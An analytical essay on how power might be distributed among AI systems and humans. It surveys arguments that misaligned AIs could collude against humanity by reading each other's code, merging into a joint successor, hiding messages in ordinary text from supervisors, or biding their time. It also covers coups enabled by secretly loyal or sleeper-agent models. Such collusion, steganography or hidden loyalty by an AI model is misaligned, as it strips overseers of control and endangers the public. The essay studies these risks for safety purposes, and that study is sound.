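# Power Among Many AI Systems and Humans: Competition, Cooperation and the Risk of Takeover

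## How many powers there will be, and who will side with whom

One of the oldest worries in AI safety is that humans could lose control of the world to machines far more capable than themselves. Advanced AI is arriving in a world with many parties, though much of the writing on this worry describes only two, humans and machines. Several companies build the leading systems, rival states back them, and customers run copies of the same system for conflicting purposes. Any of these parties may compete with, trade with, ally with or fight the others, and so may the AI systems themselves if they come to act on goals of their own.

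How many actors will hold power is a separate question from who will side with whom, though the picture of humans against machines merges the two. Humans might oppose AIs, or some humans and AIs might side together against other humans and AIs. Even if a single actor ruled everybody, that actor might be an AI or a government whose AIs obey it.

### Terms

In a unipolar outcome, one actor holds enough power that no other can check it. That actor can be an AI, a company, a state or a united group, for example a country whose automated armies and factories no alliance could resist. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold power and none can impose its will on all the others, as in today's world of rival nuclear states. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the terms more narrowly in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, counting only superintelligences,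 meaning AIs far more capable than any human. They expect that superintelligences acting on their own to gain power would be more or less the only actors shaping the future. This definition excludes human groups from the start, though they allow that humans might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. The wider definition is better here because it is disputed whether a human group can still be a power.

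A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, gives his threshold as "complete world domination". The lead required depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since someone with a stock of lethal pathogens could threaten everyone without being able to govern them.

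Readers of Grace's notes argued over two possible historical examples. In the first, Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. One reader objected that hostages and disease had helped them, and another that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that an AI could find local allies too. The second example was the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and that destroying a few of its cities would not have defeated it. Nobody knows who was right, since the United States did not try. An actor may have such an advantage and not use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that much of what stops humans from using one,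 such as their reluctance to risk everything on a fifty-fifty bet, would not restrain an artificial system.

A takeover means using such a lead, or a lucky moment, to seize control that others can no longer take back. For example, the head of a company would carry out a takeover if he hid a loyalty to himself in the army's AI systems and then ordered them to arrest the government, leaving nobody who could undo it. A landslide election is not a takeover, because the voters can reverse it a few years later. Several AIs could seize control together and divide it, so a takeover does not always lead to a unipolar outcome. States could also create a unipolar outcome without a takeover by forming a world government by treaty.

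Disempowerment means that humans lose their influence over what happens, whether or not anyone seizes it. British monarchs, for example, last refused to sign a bill of Parliament in 1708. No one has deposed the monarchy since, but over generations it lost its say in government. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* similarly warns that even if many organisations share in slow and peaceful progress, keeping biological humans alive could become a less and less profitable use of resources.

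### Two questions, four cases

Who sides with whom depends heavily on whether AIs are aligned, meaning that they try to do what the people they answer to want. If most AIs are aligned and each has its own owner, they take their owners' sides in disputes, so each side includes both humans and AIs. If most are misaligned, owners can no longer count on their AIs' support, though the AIs may still disagree with one another.

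| | The line runs between humans and AIs | The lines run through both groups |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | A single misaligned AI outgrows every rival and takes the world from all humans. | A state or company uses obedient AIs to dominate all other humans and their AIs. |
| **Many powers** | Several AIs respect one another's property and help themselves to what humans own. | Rival states, each with its own AIs, arm, bargain and form blocs, as states did in the Cold War. |

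The top left cell is the familiar scenario. The less familiar one below it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the book's website, they imagine two AIs that agree on what belongs to whom and see no reason to include humans in the agreement, much as a farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

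Events can also start in one cell and end in another. In his reply about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look from outside like a third world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. During the war, this case belongs in the bottom-right cell. When the war ends and the adviser turns out to be in charge, the case belongs in the top-left cell, and the humans on the winning side will have been wrong about which contest they were in.

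Human disempowerment can occur in both columns of the table, so it has no cell of its own. It is certain in the left-hand column, where AIs take control from humans, and possible in the right-hand column, where humans may keep leading their blocs in name while AIs make more and more of the decisions.

### How many AIs is one AI?

Suppose a company trains one model and a thousand customers each run ten copies of it. There is one AI if we count sets of weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), ten thousand if we count running copies, and a thousand if we count the customers who give the orders.

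Grace assesses power by counting strategic units. She notes that all the copies of an AI together might outdo the joint efforts of the rest of humanity, yet the AI could still lack a decisive strategic advantage because different parties control the copies. She adds that new technologies usually spread this way, with many parties controlling them. If a developer sold versions adapted to each buyer's goals, its AI would be everywhere, but the agents would be acting for much of society.

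That answer assumes that the copies do what their owners want. Twenty years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had considered copies with wills of their own in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the original person would and that anyone with the hardware can duplicate. Copies start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. He thought some families of copies might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. Some might centralise the decision about how many further copies to make. He also asked which copies a court should punish for a crime that one of them committed. One of Grace's readers suggested that an AI could create altered copies of itself so that the law treats them as separate entities, and so escape blame for what they do.

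In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "a single AI" to mean any amount of powerful thinking machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself" as it grows. Under this working definition, copies that work toward the same end are parts of one AI, however many there are.

Two copies of one model might negotiate a lease, one for the landlord and one for the tenant. If each pursues its client's interest, they are rivals, even though their weights are identical. If they instead agree on terms that serve some aim of the model's own, they are one party, and neither client is represented. An observer who sees only the signed lease may be unable to tell which happened. The same copies may also compete over leases but act together when someone proposes to replace the model, so the number of powers can change with what is at stake.

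The definition also applies across models. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs from rival companies might jointly build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or find a way to fuse. By their test, the result would be one AI with several makers. The two questions are therefore more closely linked than the table suggests. The better AIs cooperate with one another, the fewer separate AIs there are, so the many-powers case on the left gradually becomes the one above it.

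The word "seriously" is somewhat vague. Branches of a bank compete for bonuses but are still one bank. Yudkowsky and Soares say the question is probably more about words than substance. That seems right for their purpose, since humans facing AIs that act together gain little from knowing how many there are. The question matters much more to someone who uses one AI to check another's work, because the check is of very little use if the two are pieces of the same AI in this sense.

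There can also be fewer powers than minds. One power can contain many agents with different goals, as a democracy does, as long as something at the top can settle matters between them.

### Where the two pictures came from

Bostrom gave the single dominant power its usual name, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which writes up remarks he first published informally in 2002, defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart would qualify. A moral code that enforced itself everywhere would also qualify if it were strict enough to coordinate what everyone did. By the EA Forum's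 account of the term, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent. An Earth government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton was neutral. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that a divided world cannot, but if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. He thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form one eventually.

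Yudkowsky described how one AI could get ahead of the others. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post of December 2008, he compared an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures to an investor who reinvests his returns. A constant investment in a bond pays out in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *t* is time and *m* the rate of return. With reinvestment, growth depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. He did not claim that self-improvement would follow this exact curve, but he expected it either to peter out or to "go FOOM", and thought a pace that humans could comfortably follow improbable. One reader objected that *m* can take any value, so one cannot tell from the equation whether growth would be fast or slow without estimating *m*. If self-improvement did run away, the first system to start might leave all others behind. *Seq Rerun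 Singletons Rule OK* summarises Yudkowsky's view that a benign singleton may be preferable to many agents who compete for resources and are protected only by constant defence and deterrence.

In a 1994 essay, Hanson described a world with many uploaded minds and no ruler. The uploads take out loans to pay for new copies of themselves, flood whole professions and drive wages down. In his debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he doubted that a small team of AI minds could improve itself in isolation and take over the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades.

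Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then covered both possibilities, with one chapter on decisive strategic advantage and another on multipolar scenarios. Later writers have divided multipolar scenarios into narrower topics. The index page *Multipolar Scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, lists a piece by Andrew Critch on what multipolar failure looks like and one by Thane Ruthenis on why AIs with conflicting goals might still ally against humans.

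### The actors in late 2026

No singleton exists in late 2026, and the actors vary widely. The best-known American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The United States and China can regulate the laboratories on their soil, buy from them or commandeer them, and the European Union regulates anyone who sells there. The laboratories also depend on other firms. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Amazon and Microsoft own many of the data centres. The actors also include agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies run large numbers of agents, many of them copies of a few models. A single agent is not a power in the way a state is, but a large population of agents might count as one if it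 could act together, which depends on how its members behave toward each other.

### Six views

The debate includes six views about who would end up with power. Some are compatible, so a person can hold several at once.

- AIs will find it easier to make and keep bargains with one another than with humans, and so will side together against them.
- Conflict will run between mixed coalitions, alliances with both humans and AIs among their members, because neither humans nor AIs share enough interests to form a single side.
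- Many AIs can keep one another in check, since any one that reaches for control will meet resistance from the rest.
- Competition can strip humans of power without a takeover, as each firm or state hands over one more decision to AI in order to keep up.
- Many rival powers make war more likely, and humans may die in it even if no one is aiming at them.
- Trade and property law can keep the peace, because AIs that gain from secure ownership and exchange have a reason to leave human property alone.

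## The view that AIs would side with one another against humans

Yudkowsky thinks that rivalry among superintelligences that didn't care about humans would not stop them from taking everything. In a passage that a commenter reproduces in the LessWrong thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and says that the obvious equilibrium is for them to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is an arrangement that no party gains by leaving. The AIs need not like one another for this to hold. Each would rather split the world twenty ways than fight nineteen equals for it. None would gain by setting aside a twenty-first share for humans, who could neither fight for it nor tell whether the AIs were cheating them.

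If he is right, humans would lose control of the world to ten misaligned AIs as surely as to one. But his claim depends on AIs being able to make deals with one another that they could not, or would not, make with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways AIs could do this in *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue from general principles and offer no experiments, which leaves open whether the neural networks of 2026 could use any of these methods.

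### How AIs might come to trust one another

An AI is a program, so another AI might be able to read it and see how it will behave. This could let AIs make agreements without the courts that people rely on when they sign a contract and can't be sure of each other's honesty. Suppose two AIs would each give up its weapons if it were sure that the other would too. If they show each other their code and each finds the rule "disarm if the other side disarms", both can disarm on the same day without anyone to police them. Humans could not join such an agreement, because they cannot read an AI well enough to catch it lying.

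Today's AIs cannot reliably verify one another's promises by inspecting their weights. Nobody wrote a network's billions of weights by hand, and although researchers can link some patterns of activity inside a model to particular concepts, no published method can establish from the weights that a model will keep a promise in circumstances it has never met. Developers also keep the weights of many of their best models secret. An AI that obtained the weights would still have to make sure they belonged to the system it was dealing with, since a dishonest AI could show it the weights of an honest model. Copies of a single model can more easily guess each other's behavior by considering what they would do in the other's place, but they may guess wrong because they may have different instructions and have read different things.

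If existing minds are too complex to read, AIs might rebuild themselves in a form that others can check, much as a company hires auditors so that strangers will lend to it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may seem like a lot of hassle, but an AI that could guarantee its word could make many more deals. Current models can do a small part of this by writing ordinary programs that any programmer can read, such as one that holds a payment until both sides deliver. Such a program secures only the payment, so the model could still cheat on everything else. Nobody knows how to train a network so that outsiders can verify its honesty, and developers control the access that a model would need to retrain itself.

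AIs could also build a successor together, so that they would not have to trust one another for long. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, explains how in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a human can. Each AI states its values as a mathematical function of how the world turns out, and together they build an agent that maximises a weighted sum of these functions:

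*U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ*

Here *uᵢ* is how good an outcome is by the values of AI *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight that AI negotiated. The AIs then hand all their resources to the new agent. Humans cannot take part because they do not know how to state their values in this form or how to check whether an agent has them. One of the AIs could teach them, but it would then have to share with one more party.

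A weighted sum can be hard to agree on. Suppose that one AI wants as many factories as possible, another wants as many telescopes as possible, both cost the same, and the two AIs settle on weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The successor gains 0.6 for every factory it builds and 0.4 for every telescope, so it builds only factories. The second AI would foresee this and hold out for a guaranteed share. Ruthenis himself mentions that any of the AIs could also sabotage the successor during construction to favour its own values. He expects superintelligences to cope, since humans sometimes negotiate treaties. He suggests that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it has the values they agreed on.

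Engineers can already merge networks crudely, by averaging the weights of models trained from the same base model or by training one model on the outputs of several. This can combine their skills. But nobody can write down a current model's goals as a function, so nobody could give each model its agreed share of influence over the merged model or check that it had that share.

AIs need no new technology to leave humans out of a deal, because any two that can exchange messages can agree between themselves on who gets what. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to mice in a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They would expect the city's human residents to end up with almost all the real power, though they could not say when or how. Today's models can exchange messages well enough to make such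 a deal, but humans are not yet as weak as the mice, because they still own the data centres and can switch them off.

### Karnofsky on the balance of power

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than humans could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. He assumed that an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he used, the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same machines.

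Karnofsky thought that a common reply to horror stories about AI was reasonable in many cases: a balance of power would prevent disaster, since lots of companies and governments would have their own AIs. But if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, he said, the AIs on every side should be counted together and their total numbers and resources compared with those of humans. These AIs would mostly behave well until they were ready, just as people who hate their government mostly avoid hopeless uprisings and wait until they can rise together.

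Karnofsky openly assumed coordination, asking readers to suppose that humans, for some weird reason, consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He left the question of why the AIs would do so for later. His reply to the balance-of-power objection is correct if the AIs unite, but it gives no reason to think that they will. He also suggested that AIs might recruit human allies by sincerely promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge. If humans would believe such promises, AIs could make deals with humans as well as with one another.

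### Ruthenis on alliances between enemies

Ruthenis tries to show that AIs would unite. He starts from a plan to control misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. For example, one AI could supervise another and earn a reward for reporting it. Neither is loyal to the other, so it is not obvious why they would conspire.

One possible reason comes from logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Ruthenis argues that superintelligences would come to reason alike, because every combination of goal and situation has a best action and better reasoners get closer to finding it. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. Two AIs that are certain to choose alike will either both betray each other or both conspire, and since both do better by conspiring, they conspire without communicating. Ruthenis compares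 them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third criminal who doesn't know them tells a different story and gives himself away, though the other two meant him no harm.

Agents who reason alike probably don't have to choose alike. Two excellent chess players make different moves in different positions, and an AI that supervises a rival has different evidence and goals from the AI it supervises. Ruthenis finds it plausible that agents who reason alike would choose alike, but says he does not need that argument.

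His main argument is that the strong can negotiate with one another faster and more often than the weak can negotiate with anyone, and every extra round gives the strong another chance to protect their interests. He thinks this is why oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population, and why colonial powers with long histories of war still helped one another enslave native tribes.

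Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the chosen ally's diplomats meet the enemy many times between their meetings with the tribe member, and they hint at the offer to score points in other disputes. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Eventually the enemy understands the whole scheme and makes the ally a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe together. Ruthenis thinks AIs under human supervision could also negotiate this way, by hiding messages in ordinary text through changes of phrasing too subtle for humans to notice.

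The story is believable, but the tribe loses because its enemy outbids it, and AIs might not always be able to outbid humans. Humans have much more to offer than a tribe with local knowledge, at least while they own the chips and the power stations. A commenter on the post objects that the AIs might not all be equally misaligned. He suggests that partly aligned AIs might unite around humanity's interests, as the Allies in the Second World War united around democracy, and that the misaligned ones might form an opposing bloc.

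### Horses and Atlantis

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) called it quite implausible that all AGIs would merge into a single system to defeat the checks that competition imposes on them. A LessWrong commenter, who must be Kokotajlo because he calls the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* his own, discussed this point.

Kokotajlo thinks that well-organised groups have always bewildered less organised ones. A tiger that has killed a child cannot understand why the whole band would risk their lives to attack it when the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who raid a village do not expect thousands of farmers to spend years preparing a punitive expedition. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected the balance of power among them to protect his people would have been disastrously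 wrong.

He then considers which coalitions could form. All the AIs but one might join with humans to defeat the remaining AI. The winners would then have to decide whom to drop next, and since AIs would be gaining power quickly, humans would sooner or later be a burden to their own side. An AI faction that didn't have to worry about hurting humans might also fight more effectively. For a while, each faction might have human followers won over by false promises. In the end, he thinks, the AIs would gang up on humans as humans did on horses and farm animals.

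Hanson himself apparently replied that AIs might well become powerful but would not naturally form a coalition against humans. He agreed that horses are terrible at coordination compared with humans, but said that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society, "with each human originally in the service of a particular horse".

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece, which European explorers discover in 1500. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can land without permission. Atlanteans may use European tools, but their religion forbids them to learn European languages or understand European ideas. Humans might similarly use what AIs invent without being able to keep up with the research. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, and by 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly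 the whole economy, including research. Every European arrives in the service of an Atlantean, and the change is gradual, but Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should have feared for their lives and rights long before 1800.

When another reader asked what to read on why AIs would be better at coordinating, Kokotajlo knew of no single text with all the arguments, so he listed his own. He argued that humans are probably far from the best possible coordinators, so AIs should overtake them at this as at other things. AIs might also use methods closed to humans, such as reading each other's source code. Societies have become better at coordinating over history, and he expected the trend to continue with AI. Lastly, humans have already carried out successful coups, so conspirators slightly better than human should manage too. He allowed that developers might train AIs to be bad at coordinating, for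 example by rewarding them for betraying one another, but he did not expect this by default.

The Atlantis story is a good answer to the view that gradual change and a servant's position are enough to keep a growing population harmless, but a weaker answer to the point about horses. Kokotajlo's Europeans can recognize one another on sight, and the slaves among them have a common interest in ending slavery. Whether AIs serving rival owners would have any such common interest is what the two were arguing about. Kokotajlo replies that having built the AIs helps humans only if they solve alignment or limit what AIs can do. That is right for AIs that have no loyalty to anyone. But training might partly succeed, leaving some AIs attached to their owners and others not, and then the AIs would have no obvious side to take.

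### Paying an AI to inform on the others

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years, in April 2025. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and build a joint successor that kills humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied that humans would have better defences than they do in the scenario. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted this reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where Lukas Finnveden commented that several misaligned superintelligences would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

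Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI could report all the others, and humans can openly offer a reward for doing so. Another commenter, GideonF, imagined one of three AIs using humanity's resources to defeat the other two in exchange for 80 percent of everything within reach in space, much more than the third it would get from an equal split among the AIs.

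GideonF's deal requires humans to trust the AI to leave them their 20 percent after it has won, when nobody could force it to. Ruthenis objected that humans cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither enforce the terms nor check that it means to keep them. If they asked the AI for tools to check with, it would give them faulty ones. This objection has less force against Davidson's proposal, in which an AI informer delivers the information first and collects the reward afterwards, so the AI has to trust the humans.

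Davidson thought humans had the advantage in making credible promises. They can promise rewards through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI that plots a takeover is already lying and breaking the law, which gives its fellow plotters little reason to believe it. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for similar reasons. Finnveden expected the AIs to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they would not need to rely on promises. He also thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover.

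Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without the consent of all humanity, and that an AI might accept a small offer if extra resources soon stopped mattering to it. Finnveden agreed about AIs with such modest wants, which he said might be happy with a big bitcoin wallet. But he thought it would be difficult for a few individuals to give an AI legal rights that humans were unlikely to take back, or weapons it could use to punish humans for breaking their word.

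As a rough calculation, suppose three AIs plot to take over the world and divide it equally, their plot succeeds with probability *p*, and they get nothing if it fails. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects *p*/3 from plotting. If humans offer it 80 percent for informing on the others, and it thinks it will collect with probability *q*, it expects 0.8*q* from informing, so it informs when *q* is greater than about 0.42*p*. It must think it has at least a 42 percent chance of collecting if the plot is certain to work, and at least a 21 percent chance if the plot is as likely to fail as to succeed.

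If twenty AIs plot a takeover, each expects at most 5 percent of the world, so a human offer of 10 percent can tempt one of them if it trusts the humans enough. The number of AIs therefore matters, and so does the difficulty of the takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses assume AIs could take over very easily, and that without this assumption an AI's decision whether to try becomes much more complicated.

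Adding AIs to a plot also adds chances that one of them will inform on the others. If each of twenty AIs independently has a 5 percent chance of informing, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. But their decisions may not be independent, because copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same offer in the same way. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there are basically ten minds that decide almost everything. A conspiracy of millions might therefore contain only a few potential informers.

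Humans would also have to believe the informer. Finnveden thought that, beyond some level of AI capability, humans probably could not judge which faction was telling the truth, because the proof might depend on facts they could not observe or arguments they could not follow. Davidson hoped for evidence humans could understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its weights out of the company's computers. He conceded that the AIs might choose only plots too complicated for an informer to explain, though this would leave them fewer to choose from. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which humans win this way, and Finnveden said that a scenario in which humans make such deals might make the idea feel more likely to him.

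### Why rational AIs might still fail to agree

Bargaining theorists have long known that rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them, because each gains by exaggerating its strength and none can be sure that the others will keep their word later. Intelligence alone does not solve either problem. Cleverer AIs are harder to fool, but they are also better at bluffing. An AI that expects to become far stronger within a year will find it hard to convince the others that it won't then demand a larger share.

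If AIs could reliably inspect one another's minds, both problems would largely be solved, since each AI could see how strong its rivals were and whether they meant to keep their promises. The objection is therefore strong against AIs built like today's networks but much weaker against the superintelligences that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If AIs gradually learn to inspect one another, they may be dangerous for a period before they can trust one another.

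Even in that period, humans would not be safe just because the AIs had failed to agree. Colonial powers often quarrelled over who should have a territory, but its inhabitants did not regain it when talks broke down. Humans would benefit only if some AI wanted their help enough to offer something in return. They would then also face a commitment problem, because that AI might soon be too strong for them to hold it to the bargain.

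The objection does count against the claim that the number of AIs hardly matters. Two AIs need to trust only each other, but twenty AIs form 190 pairs, and a falling-out within any pair could give humans a warning while they can still switch the AIs off.

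## The view that conflict will run between mixed groups of humans and AIs

On this view, most serious conflicts, including those between states, will set one group of humans and AIs against another, because AIs will work inside organisations whose interests already clash. Suppose two shipping companies want the same port contract. Each has AIs that draft its bid, look for weaknesses in the rival bid and write to the port authority. These AIs get their instructions, data and computing power from their own company and succeed when it wins, so nothing in their work gives them a reason to help the other side.

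This could happen even if the AIs are not perfectly aligned. As long as humans control what AIs need, a selfish AI can have good reasons to side with the humans closest to it. For example, an AI that secretly wanted as many copies of itself as possible could get them by making its company rich enough to buy more hardware. A pact with a rival company's AI might eventually get it more copies, but the two would have to negotiate in secret, and it could lose everything if its owner found out.

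### Whom the AIs answer to

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity if they united. One reader thought it unlikely that we would ever see "AI workers of the world unite". The reader argued that corporations will run most AIs, and that each corporation will want its AIs to obey it, whatever its views on the fate of humanity. Each corporation will use other AIs to watch its own, and can also study them with interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what happens inside a network. A rival's AI lacks this access, so it cannot simply read the code as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

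Karnofsky answered that this assumed powerful alignment techniques, which many people doubt will exist. The reader replied that the point held however good the techniques were, because almost anything that helps AIs trust one another also helps humans oversee them. If AIs plot by email, for example, a human can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Anyone who claims that AIs could easily learn each other's intentions while humans could not learn them at all therefore needs to explain why the same methods would work for AIs and fail for humans.

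One obvious explanation is that the AIs might be much cleverer than their overseers. Two AIs could then exchange proofs of honesty that no human can follow. Companies in a hurry may not inspect their systems carefully anyway. The reader's argument seems good for AIs of roughly human ability and weaker as they surpass it.

The reader did not think obedient AIs would make the world safe. Agency would be spread across AIs, corporations, states and individual people, rather than split between one population of AIs and one of humans. In an arms company, for example, an AI might pursue a production target while the company seeks profit, the government seeks victory and an engineer mostly wants to keep her job. She and the government might side against the company over safety rules, then side with it against a foreign competitor. Nobody knows how to make such a system as a whole serve humanity,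 even if every AI in it does what its owner asks.

### The allies of Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show what can happen to members of a mixed coalition. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought him and then joined him. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending. Peoples who resented Inca rule then helped Pizarro.

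The historian Matthew Restall argues that the traditional story gives these allies far too little credit. They usually outnumbered the Spaniards many times over and had aims of their own. A Tlaxcalan noble in 1521 could reasonably have seen the war as the defeat of an old enemy with foreign help. Yet the Spaniards came to rule their allies too. Tlaxcala kept its own council and some privileges, but it was subject to the Spanish crown.

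The Spaniards were not obviously the strongest member of the coalition when it formed, but more of them kept arriving by sea while epidemics killed both their allies and their enemies. A group that allies with AIs should therefore consider whose power will grow during the alliance, as well as who is stronger at the start. A misaligned AI could offer ambitious humans an advantage over their rivals and gain a little influence each time they accept. The humans might be right that each bargain is worth taking and still end up under the AI's control.

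In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo considered both conquests and the career of Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover. Afonso seized several of the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century. New diseases cannot explain his success, because Europeans and Asians had long shared most of their infections. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if its members are divided. Cortés, for example, had to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other in a civil war.

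These are three successes out of many attempts. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Local alliances also can't have been enough on their own, or local powers would have built such empires by allying with one another. Hanson's point about horses applies here too, since the Tlaxcalans didn't own Cortés and couldn't switch him off. Still, the conquests show that a group with members on both sides of a war may not be in charge afterwards, and the same could be true of humans.

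### How a few people could seize power

The member who comes to dominate a mixed coalition may also be human. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the scenario of a single rogue AI doesn't cover all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and point out that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. For example, a head of state could order obedient robots to occupy parliament.

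Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but some units went over to the Russian government and an elite KGB unit did not storm the government's headquarters. The coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may never give the order.

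*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, explains how AI could remove this check. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, including systems that can control robots. Forethought expects the main danger to come from the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

A leader could replace staff with AIs that are loyal to him alone. This might happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a rival power hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience may achieve little, since AIs can do the strikers' work.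 The new ruler could also replace the people who helped him, so his human allies might fare no better than his opponents.

AIs might also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company whose AIs have replaced most of its engineers could tell those AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some controlled weapons for the army. No other human would need to know. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Tests might miss such a loyalty, especially if the company understood AI much better than government inspectors did.

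The plotters may not need to get their AIs into the army if they alone have access to the best systems. Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI systems are as efficient as the human brain by then. A few executives or officials who kept such a workforce to themselves could have it hack the army's existing robots, or design new weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle. They would not have to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. The same workforce could also help them insert hidden loyalties that nobody else can find.

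All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote, and the routes through the army or the civil service also require those institutions to hand much of their work to machines. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead of the others but still serious if several are level. Its argument does not depend on whether alignment succeeds, because aligned AIs may do what a would-be dictator wants, while AIs whose misalignment goes unnoticed may help him into power and then take it for themselves.

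Forethought recommends that developers train AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove some of these protections on the way to seizing power, but he might never consider a coup if he didn't see a clear opportunity.

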